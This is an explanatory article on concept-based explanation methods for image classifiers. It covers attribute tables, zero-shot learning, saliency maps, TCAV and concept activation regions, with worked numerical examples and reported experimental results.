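# Concept-Based Explanation Methods: From Attribute Tables to Images

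## What a concept explanation is

Concept-based explanation methods explain a machine-learning model's decisions using properties that people have names for, such as stripes, hooves or bone spurs. Most of them deal with neural networks that classify images. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and no single number means anything to a person. An explanation that refers only to the numbers, or to the pixels behind them, leaves much of the interpreting to the reader. A concept explanation uses the terms a zoologist or a radiologist would use to give a reason.

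Concept explanations are simplest when somebody has already recorded the properties. A table of animals may have a column for each attribute. An attribute is a named property, such as "has hooves", with a recorded value for each case or class. An explanation of a model that uses the table can refer to these columns. A photograph has no columns, so somebody must first decide what "striped" means in a photograph and how to detect it.

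### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue, and outputs one number, the class score, for each class it can choose between. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a typical network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which gives every photograph 1,000 scores. A final step usually converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which users read as probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw scores for their analysis because the probability of one class can rise when only the scores of the others fall.

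A network turns pixels into class scores through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before it. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron, or unit. Anyone analysing the network can split it at a chosen layer into a part that turns an image into activations and a part, called the head, that turns those activations into class scores. *Concept-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), gives the conventional account that early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts, and the highest ones to whole objects.

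One way to examine this account is to train a linear classifier on the activations. A linear classifier multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ + b > 0

Here z₁ to zₘ are the activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Each image can be pictured as a point in a space with m dimensions. The classifier divides this space with a flat boundary, and the weights form an arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the "yes" side. A small classifier of this kind, trained on activations to predict whether some property is present, is called a probe. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that probes for colours did well at every layer of an image network, while probes for objects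 and people became more accurate in the higher layers. This roughly fits the conventional account.

The other tool is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes when each input number changes slightly. If the rate for one pixel value is 0.2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the same list of weights for every image. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes the score only near the given image. The same calculation can start from any layer, giving the rate at which the score changes with each activation in that layer. Concept methods use this heavily.

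### One photograph of a zebra, explained twice

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a zebra in dry grass. The established way to explain the result is a saliency map, an image of the same size in which each pixel's brightness shows its influence on the class score. To compute theirs, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value, then kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network and needs no labels beyond the classes.

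For the zebra, the bright area might cover the animal's flank. This is useful, since a map that was bright over the grass would suggest that the classifier might rely on the background. But the stripes, the black-and-white colouring and the curve of the body all occupy the same pixels, so the map cannot separate them. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, had the same problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, mainly the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. When they divided the influence among the network's internal detectors and named each detector from example images, the most relevant property was the dotted texture of the plumage, although the undivided map had drawn attention to the head.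 They acknowledge that the names rested on their own interpretation of the examples.

A concept explanation relates a network's output to a concept chosen by the person asking, such as stripes. For example, it might state that the "zebra" score rises when the network's activations shift slightly in the direction typical of striped things. Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as the share of a class's photographs for which such a shift raises the class score. This describes zebras in general, whereas a saliency map applies to one picture.

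Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers saw saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They got the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered two kinds of map and included no concept explanations, so it is evidence against those maps but provides little evidence on whether concepts would have helped the workers more.

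The two kinds of explanation can be combined. Achtibat and colleagues produce a separate map for each concept, and so do Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) in *ConEx*. *ConEx* still lists the weak connection between important pixels and meaningful concepts as one of the main faults of visual explanation.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a review by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), quotes one that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision, and reports others that equate it with any notion describable in natural language or with a meaningful region of an image. Requiring importance is awkward because a property that made no difference to the model would not count as a concept, so nobody could find that a concept was unimportant. Defining concepts as regions is too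 narrow, since "rainy" has no particular place in a photograph.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid both problems by defining a concept as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1:

c : X → [0, 1]

X is the set of possible inputs, 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between represent degrees. "Striped" might give a zebra 1, a polar bear 0 and a horse in the shadow of a fence a value in between. The formula alone is too broad, because it also admits a function that gives 1 to every photograph with an even number of dark pixels, which no one would accept as a reason. It therefore needs the condition, which Kůr and colleagues state in words, that people can understand the property. Some researchers drop this condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)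 counts any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, even one that human vocabulary does not cover. This definition suits the study of a network's internals, but readers cannot use an explanation whose terms mean nothing to them.

Yes-or-no functions can also represent a property with more than two values, with one function for each value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and uses the concept "number of empty targets". This concept has values from one to four, so four functions can represent it.

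A concept in this sense differs from several things that people easily confuse with it:

- A feature is any quantity that a model receives or computes. In a table, "has hooves" can be a feature and a concept at once. The blue value of one pixel is a feature only. A photograph also has its stripes whether or not any network computes something corresponding to them.
- A neuron is a part of one particular network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared single neurons with labelled concepts and found that one neuron can match several, while earlier work had shown that one concept often involves several neurons. They also mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, which loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%.
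- A class label is what the classifier puts out. "Zebra" fits the definition of a concept, but "zebra, because zebra" explains nothing. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, accordingly puts the interest in concepts missing from the output, such as body parts in the case of a pedestrian detector.
- A word is a name for a concept. As *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out, "red" and the Latin "rubrum" apply to the same objects, so two words share one concept. The opposite also happens: "crane" names a bird and a machine.

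"Medical setting" is a harder case than "striped". An operating theatre gets 1 and a beach gets 0. The definition also requires a value for a vet's surgery, or for a living room where a visiting doctor wears a stethoscope, but doesn't determine which. Two careful people could therefore produce different functions under the same name. Researchers often use examples to specify the concept. In *Cause and Effect* (2021), a set of clinic photographs can represent "clinic" and a set of stethoscope photographs "stethoscope". The examples may then define something other than the name suggests. If every clinic photograph contains a white coat, a probe trained on them may respond to white coats. Kim and colleagues found a mild case of this when they trained a classifier on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to "CEO" were pinstripes, which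 they connected with suits and ties.

"Looks friendly" adds a further difficulty, because the answer depends on who is looking. If a hundred people judged a face, a value of 0.7 could be the share who found it friendly. For the narrowing of a knee joint, 0.7 would more naturally be a degree of severity, and as the output of a probe it is often an estimated probability that the concept is present. All three readings satisfy the definition, and one cannot tell from the number alone which applies. The definition therefore covers the hard cases, but it specifies only the form of the values. Each method must separately choose who sets them and from what evidence.

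### Two distinctions among the methods

Some methods introduce concepts into the explanation after training, while others build them into the model. A post-hoc method analyses a trained model without changing it, so it suits networks already in use. However, the network may never have formed the concept in question, or the explanation may lack faithfulness, which is agreement with the network's computation. A concept bottleneck model has built-in concepts. It first predicts a set of concepts and then predicts the label from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an apparent bone spur is an artefact and sees how its grade for the knee changes. Such a model usually requires a new round of training, with concept labels for the training images.

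The second distinction is where the concepts come from. People may name them in advance and supply examples or labels, but then the method can explain a network only in terms of concepts they thought of. Alternatively, an algorithm may search a network's activations for recurring patterns, and people then try to name each pattern by inspecting images that show it. Lee and colleagues point out that people still have to name the patterns, and that some may be hard to interpret.

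A method can be post-hoc or built in, and either kind can use named concepts or find its own. Testing a trained network for stripes is post-hoc and uses a named concept. A bottleneck of bone spurs and joint spaces also uses named concepts, but it is built in. Schwalbe describes a post-hoc method that finds its own concepts by grouping image patches with similar activations. Lee and colleagues describe networks with built-in concepts, which learn prototypes during training and classify a new image by its resemblance to them.

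### Three recurring datasets

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same attribute values by majority vote, then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which reduced the original 312 to 112. Because of the vote, a bird whose belly is hidden is still labelled with its species' belly colour.

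The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset has 36,369 data points. Each is a knee x-ray of one patient at one visit, with a grade for the severity of arthritis. Koh and colleagues use 10 ordinal clinical concepts (values with an order, such as none, mild, severe) for bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space. Radiologists assessed most of these concepts only in patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. The processed data contain a zero for all other patients, so some zeros mean that the concept was not assessed.

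Bau and colleagues built Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, by merging existing image datasets with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a total of 1,197 labels, each corresponding to an English word. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

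## Explanations from a given table of attributes, and what images lack

A model that takes recorded attributes as its input and combines them by a short formula needs no separate explanation method. Suppose a table of animals has three yes-or-no columns, "stripes", "hooves" and "lives in water", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a model computes a zebra score from them:

2 × stripes + 3 × hooves − 4 × lives in water

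A zebra scores 5, a tiger 2 and a dolphin −4. The formula shows that the zebra scored higher than the tiger because its hooves added 3 points and the other two columns were equal. A rule such as "stripes and hooves, therefore zebra" can be read the same way. In both cases the explanation is the computation itself, so it always matches how the result was reached.

A model can be hard to understand even when every column in its input table has a name. A large neural network could take the same table as input, but nobody could follow how it combined the columns. With three yes-or-no columns, a patient reader could still list all eight possible rows and the output for each, but with 85 such columns there are more than 10²⁵ possible rows.

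### Recognising animals from a description

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) applied this template to photographs in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They wanted to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training images, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and only a few have labelled image collections. They described each new class by its attributes and learned the attributes from photographs of other classes. Researchers call this zero-shot learning.

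The table of attributes came from psychology research that predated the project. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria's dataset page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), traces it to a 1991 article by Osherson and colleagues and a 2006 paper by Kemp and colleagues. The table gives a number for how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each of 50 animals. Lampert and colleagues gathered 30,475 images of the same animals and named the collection Animals with Attributes. Because each value applies to a whole class, the collection needed 4,250 values, compared with about 2.6 million if every image had been labelled separately.

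They used 40 of the animals for training and the other 10 for testing. Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on the 40 training animals. For a new photograph, each classifier estimates the probability that its attribute is present. The method then compares these probabilities with the table rows of the ten test animals and picks the row that fits best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, state the rule as choosing the class c with the largest value of

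∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here x is the photograph, the product runs over all the attributes m, and aₘᶜ is class c's value for attribute m in the table, either 0 or 1. The numerator is the estimated probability of that value, so for a class without hooves it is one minus the estimated probability of hooves. The denominator is the attribute prior, the share of training classes that have the value.

The rule follows from probability theory under three assumptions. First, every class has exactly one pattern of attributes, so the probability of a class is the probability of its pattern multiplied by p(c) / p(aᶜ), the share of that class among all things with the pattern. Second, all classes are equally common, so p(c) does not affect the comparison between them. Third, the attributes are independent, so the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its attribute values.

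Suppose the classifiers look at a photograph and return 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for living in water. If every attribute prior is 0.5, the denominators are the same for all classes and can be left out:

| Class | Stripes, hooves, water | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Tiger | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Dolphin | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.002 |

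The zebra's score is four times the tiger's entirely because of hooves, which contribute a factor of 0.8 to the zebra's score and 0.2 to the tiger's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, which is as easy to read as the weighted sum above. A person can also correct the result. If they look at the photograph, see paws and set hooves to 0, the zebra's score falls to 0 and the tiger's rises to 0.81.

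The priors matter when they are unequal. If 90% of the training classes had hooves, the rule would divide the zebra's score by 0.9 and the tiger's by 0.1, giving the tiger 1.62 and the zebra 0.72. The estimate of 0.8 would then count against hooves, because it is lower than the 0.9 one would guess without seeing the photograph.

Gao (2016), in university slides named after the paper *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, reports that direct attribute prediction was 40.5% accurate on the ten unseen animals, compared with 10% for guessing. An indirect variant, which first estimates how much a photograph resembles each training animal and derives the attributes from that, reached 27.8%. An ordinary classifier, which needs labelled images of the classes it is to recognise, reached 65.9%, so descriptions in words helped considerably, but less than images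 did.

### Faces as rows of a table

Other researchers were already turning photographs into tables. In *FaceTracer*, Kumar, Belhumeur and Nayar (2008) ran face images from the internet through attribute classifiers and stored the results in a searchable database. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used attributes to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for properties such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "oval face". Three online workers labeled each image, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They collected over 125,000 labels this way in a month for less than $5,000. Each face became a row of 65 scores, and another classifier compared the rows for the two faces. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, the method made 23.92% fewer errors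 than the best earlier one.

The rows are readable, but the final decision is harder to read because the last classifier draws a curved boundary through the scores and so has no list of weights. The scores also vary in accuracy, from 95.50% for "color photo" down to 64.49% for "wavy hair".

Kumar and colleagues also suspected that many cues to identity have no concise description, so they trained "simile" classifiers, which measure how closely part of a face resembles the same part of one of 60 reference people. Similes alone cut errors by 26.34%, and similes and attributes together by 31.68%. The gain from adding similes is evidence that the 65 named attributes left out information that distinguishes people.

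### Why end-to-end networks took over

Within a few years, most image classifiers were networks trained end to end. Training adjusts all the layers together to get the class right and sets no targets for the layers in between. Direct attribute prediction instead trains its classifiers to predict attributes, which may not be the best preparation for predicting classes, as Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*. They add that attributes are rarely independent, and that human labels for them are expensive and not always reliable.

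Attributes can also be harder to learn than the objects that have them. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, note that no classifier can learn to tell "furry" from "brown" using only images of brown, furry bears. The same word can also describe things that look very different, such as a bumpy road and a bumpy rash.

Akata and colleagues kept the attribute table but trained for the class directly. Their method scores how well an image and a class fit together:

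F(x, c) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(c)

θ(x) is a list of numbers describing the image, φ(c) is the class's row in the table, and W is a grid of weights that training adjusts until the correct class ranks above the others. When Xian and colleagues compared the two methods on Animals with Attributes 2, a newer collection of 37,322 images, this method reached 62.5% on unseen animals and direct attribute prediction 46.1%. On the CUB birds the figures were 54.9% and 40.0%. The product θ(x)ᵀW still contains one number per attribute, but nothing in the training requires the number for "hooves" to be high only when there are hooves. The method gained accuracy and lost the readable middle step.

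Xian and colleagues also found that earlier tests had been too easy. The underlying image network had already trained on six of the ten usual test animals, including the giant panda and the leopard. Direct attribute prediction scored 58.7% on the newer collection with the usual ten. The 46.1% comes from a new selection that excludes animals the network had trained on.

When a class has training images, adding an attribute layer often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Automatic Discovery, Association Estimation and Learning of Semantic Attributes* (2017) describes a network that recognises a thousand categories through attributes. The correct category was among its five best guesses 75% of the time, against 80% for the same architecture trained directly on the categories. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019), the attribute-based classifier was about as accurate as the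 ordinary one on Animals with Attributes (93.83% against 93.53%), more accurate on another attribute dataset (82.77% against 80.00%) and less accurate on CUB (76.90% against 81.00%). Lower accuracy therefore explains only part of the move to end-to-end networks. These networks also need no attribute labels or predefined vocabulary, which probably mattered as much. Concept bottleneck models later reintroduced the attribute layer within modern networks.

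### Four things a table supplies

The classifiers of 2009 had to infer from photographs the attributes that a table already contains. An image network commonly takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each as input, which makes 150,528 numbers.

| In a table of attributes | In a 224 × 224 colour photograph | Methods that try to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept has a column | No single number stands for a concept | Concept activation vectors, learned from examples; concept discovery, which needs no concept labels |
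| A reader can look up the value | Somebody or something must estimate it | Probes; image–text models; the concept layer of a bottleneck model |
| A user can change one value alone | Changing a concept means changing many pixels, which changes other things too | Small shifts of the activations along a concept activation vector; interventions on a bottleneck model |
| The columns are the model's whole input | The input includes the background, the lighting and everything else in the picture | Bottleneck models, whose head receives only concept values; completeness, which measures how much of the output the concepts recover |

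Each number in a photograph can be named by its color and position, such as "red value in row 80, column 112", but the same position may show a hoof in one picture and grass in the next. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, most of the 150,528 values change while the animal keeps all its attributes. Stripes depend on the relations among many pixels, which can be anywhere in the image.

Changing one concept and nothing else is harder still. One way to test whether a classifier relies on a zebra's stripes is to remove them from the photograph. In a table, this means changing one entry from 1 to 0, but in a photograph someone has to repaint the animal's flank and choose a colour. White might make it look like a pale horse, and brown like a donkey. If the zebra score then falls, the cause could be the missing stripes, the new colour or a flaw in the repainting.

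### The same four conditions in real tables

Real tables meet these conditions less well than the comparison suggests, because they have columns only for the concepts that somebody thought of. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, listed 64 attributes for 20 kinds of object, such as cats, buses and chairs, and found that a cat and a dog could have the same values for all of them. A simple classifier given the true attribute values told the classes apart with only 74% accuracy. The researchers therefore added 1,000 "discriminative" attributes, each a learned split such as one that puts cats on one side and dogs on the other. These helped to separate the classes but had no names.

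An attribute value is easy to look up in a table, but it may be wrong. Farhadi and colleagues found that online workers agreed with one another on labels 84.1% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 84.3% of the time, so expertise barely improved agreement. Recording values per class adds another error, because an attribute is marked present even in images where it is hidden. A zebra standing in tall grass is labeled as having hooves, and the same problem affects birds in CUB whose bellies are hidden.

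Anyone can change a single cell of a table, but the result may be a row that never occurs. Suppose that in some training data every hoofed animal grazes and no other animal does. Then the formulas

3 × hooves + 0 × grazes and 0 × hooves + 3 × grazes

give the same score for every row. One model explains the zebra by its feet and the other by its diet, and no test on that data can tell which explanation is better. The models come apart only on an animal such as the pig, which has hooves and does not live on grass.

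Direct attribute prediction has a related fault. If we added a "grazes" column to the worked example, also estimated at 0.8 because the classifier had detected the hooves, the zebra's lead over the tiger would grow from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16 with no new evidence from the photograph. The rule counts the hooves twice because it assumes the attributes are independent.

A column's name can also mislead, especially when a classifier fills in the column. Farhadi and colleagues noticed that wheels in photographs of cars, buses, motorbikes and trains are surrounded by metal, so a classifier trained to find wheels may learn to find metal instead and fail on a wooden carriage. The true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in their first dataset, but only 0.17 in a second dataset of different kinds of object. When classifiers trained on the first dataset were applied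 to the second, their predictions for the two attributes still had a correlation of 0.56.

To fix this, they chose the image measurements for "wheel" by comparing cars with and without visible wheels, then did the same for buses and the other vehicles. Both groups of cars are metallic, so metal cannot distinguish them. This lowered the correlation to 0.28, much closer to the true value but still above it.

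The last condition, that the columns are the model's whole input, holds for any model that works from a table. But a column can contain more information than its name suggests. In the OAI knee data, some zeros for bone spurs mean that radiologists did not assess the patient because the knee had too little arthritis. A model could use such a zero as a sign of a healthy knee without having any information about spurs.

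### Concept methods on data other than images

Image recognition took the idea of combining named attributes by a simple rule from a table made by psychologists. The methods that test an already trained network for concepts, however, did not begin with tables. Kim and colleagues demonstrated one of them, TCAV, on image classifiers from the start. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe concept activation vectors as the first formal account of concept-based explanation and say that most applications have been to images, with some successful ones on time series.

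A time series, such as a heart trace or a run of blood tests in a health record, is more like a photograph than a table of attributes. It may have a column for every moment, but its meaning comes from the shape of the curve. A doctor would describe a trend such as "worsening kidney function", which no single measurement can show.

Human activity recognition, the task of working out what a person is doing, usually from motion sensors, has used attributes directly. Here the assumption that a class has one fixed pattern fails, since people can do the same job in several ways. *Human Activity Recognition using Attribute-Based Neural Networks and Context Information* (2021) therefore generalises direct attribute prediction by letting a class have several patterns:

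p(c | x) = Σₐ p(c | a) p(a | x)

The sum runs over every possible pattern a. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million patterns, so the exact sum quickly becomes impractical. One alternative is to train a second classifier on the predicted attributes, which gives the model much the same structure as a concept bottleneck.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also give an example in which networks learned the grading system for prostate cancer on their own. The grade shows why concept methods can be useful even when every measurement has its own column. A pathologist scores the most common pattern of cancer cells and then the second most common. Scores of 3 and 4 make grade 2, while scores of 4 and 3 make grade 3. A formula that gave the two columns equal weight would produce 7 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish the two grades.

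## Testing a trained network for a named concept

A network that recognises zebras may encode stripes in its activations, even though its input images have no attribute column for them. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for this information at one layer and measures how a class score responds to it. This post-hoc method needs the network's activations and gradients, plus example images of the concept, which may come from outside the training data.

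### Finding the direction of a concept

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes at that layer.

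Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the classifier learns the weights 3 and 4. The arrow has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing both weights by 5 gives a CAV of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Real CAVs have many more numbers. Most networks tested this way are convolutional, meaning they apply the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 activations, and its CAVs have one number for each.

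The classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether the activations contain information about the concept. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the classifier's arrow doesn't represent the concept. Even an accuracy of 100% doesn't show whether the head uses the information, so TCAV needs another step to test that.

### From a direction to a score

This step uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. If a(x) is the list of activations for an image x, hₖ is the head's score for class k, and v is the CAV, the directional derivative is

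S(x) = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(a(x) + εv) − hₖ(a(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

It gives the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move along the CAV. To compute it, the analyst multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the CAV and adds up the products. In these terms, the TCAV score is

TCAV score = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

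Take the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra photographs, each with its own gradient:

| Gradient | Calculation | Derivative | Derivative if the four positive ones were 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| (0, 1) | 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| (2, −1) | 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |

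Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. In the last column the score is still 0.8, although a shift towards stripes now barely changes the zebra score of four photographs and clearly lowers that of the fifth. The average derivative falls from 0.46 to −0.04. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore means that the response is positive for most zebras, not that stripes matter much. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they note that one could use the size of the derivatives instead.

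### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, and compute a TCAV score for every run. If the concept has no consistent relation to the class, they expect the scores to average 0.5. A two-sided t-test compares the distance from 0.5 with the spread of the scores:

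t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. They also halve the threshold for significance, a Bonferroni correction for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but that score failed the test. Wherever the texture CAVs passed the test, "striped" was the most important.

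A concept can pass this test with a score very close to the neutral value of 0.5. For example, if 500 runs have a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is about 3.4, which is significant at the 0.1% level.

### Comparing related concepts

The CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To distinguish them, an analyst can train the classifier on the two sets of concept images, with no random images. The resulting relative CAV points from one concept towards the other. With three textures, the negative set for each contains images of the other two, so a relative CAV for stripes separates striped images from dotted and meshed ones.

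Suppose that, measured against random images, a shift towards stripes raises a zebra's class score at a rate of 0.5 and a shift towards dots raises it at a rate of 0.3. If each CAV is the difference between the average activations of its two image sets, the relative derivative is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for stripes and −0.2 for dots. If every zebra gives the same values, the relative TCAV score is 1 for stripes and 0 for dots, although dots also raise the class score. Relative scores rank the concepts in a chosen group, so they could change if the group changes.

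### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, mostly with relative CAVs. Many results matched common sense. "Red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts tested, even with only 30 images per concept. This fits earlier work in which a picture generated from the network's learned representation of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Other results revealed bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a concept for race, although neither gender nor race was one of the networks' classes.

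Matches with common sense are weak evidence, because a network can be right for reasons that nobody expects. Kim and colleagues therefore also applied TCAV to the four networks from their caption experiment, where they roughly knew the answer. The networks had learned to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others each caption had a set probability of being replaced by a random word. Kim and colleagues used the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions as the ground truth.

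For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth, since a network that does well without them may still have used them when present. The test also covers only a few networks and classes.

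Online workers who were shown saliency maps from two of these four networks read them correctly only 52% of the time. Whenever one of the two kinds of map showed the right answer, the other did not.

In the medical test, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it gave a fairly high score to HMA, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher level. This is consistent with the network often grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1. Nobody made that correction, so the case shows that an expert could use the score to form a hypothesis about an error, but not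 that the hypothesis was right.

### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

A TCAV score measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept only if several assumptions hold. A flat boundary must separate the activations of the concept's images from those of other images, and the CAV must represent only that concept. The result must also hold when the layer or the random images change. Critics have challenged all of these assumptions.

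Crabbé and van der Schaar see no reason to expect a flat boundary, because training rewards a network for separating its classes and gives it no information about stripes. Concept bottleneck models avoid this objection by training on concept labels. Suppose a layer with two neurons places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The head can separate any two of these animals with a straight line, but no straight line has zebras and tigers on one side and lions and cows on the other. The point (0, 0) is halfway between zebras and tigers and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to lie on both sides. A linear classifier therefore cannot find a CAV for stripes, even though the network keeps striped and plain animals well apart.

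Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the arrow with a concept activation region. They start from a function κ that is large when two lists of activations are close together, and define the concept density at activations a as

ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, aₙ⁺) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, aₙ⁻)

The first sum runs over the N concept examples and the second over the N other examples. The concept's region is roughly where the density is positive, and in practice a classifier with curved boundaries determines its border. In the example, zebras and tigers would lie in separate patches of the region. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the region.

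They tested the idea on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the CUB birds, with 200 examples of each concept and 200 without it. The curved classifiers were clearly more accurate than the linear ones, most of all in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared both scores with the share of each class's images that show the concept according to human labels:

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with human labels | Correlation of TCAV with human labels |
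|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows and missed the curve in the digit 2. However, the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class and does not use the head. Suppose every crow photograph shows a beak and the head gives beaks no weight. A perfect TCAR score for beaks would be 1, although a shift towards beaks would not change the network's score for crows. The experiments are good evidence that regions detect concepts more accurately than CAVs, but they do not show which concepts a prediction depends on.

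### Directions that carry more than one concept

A concept activation vector (CAV) trained on pictures of red things may also point towards whatever else those pictures share. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues study this using Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes in which they control which concepts occur together and which define each class. In one version, all combinations were equally likely. In a second, only triangles could be red. In a third, red and triangles always occurred together.

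They trained a network on each version and compared its CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. "Red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as to themselves. Colours that exclude one another, such as red and blue, often had negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

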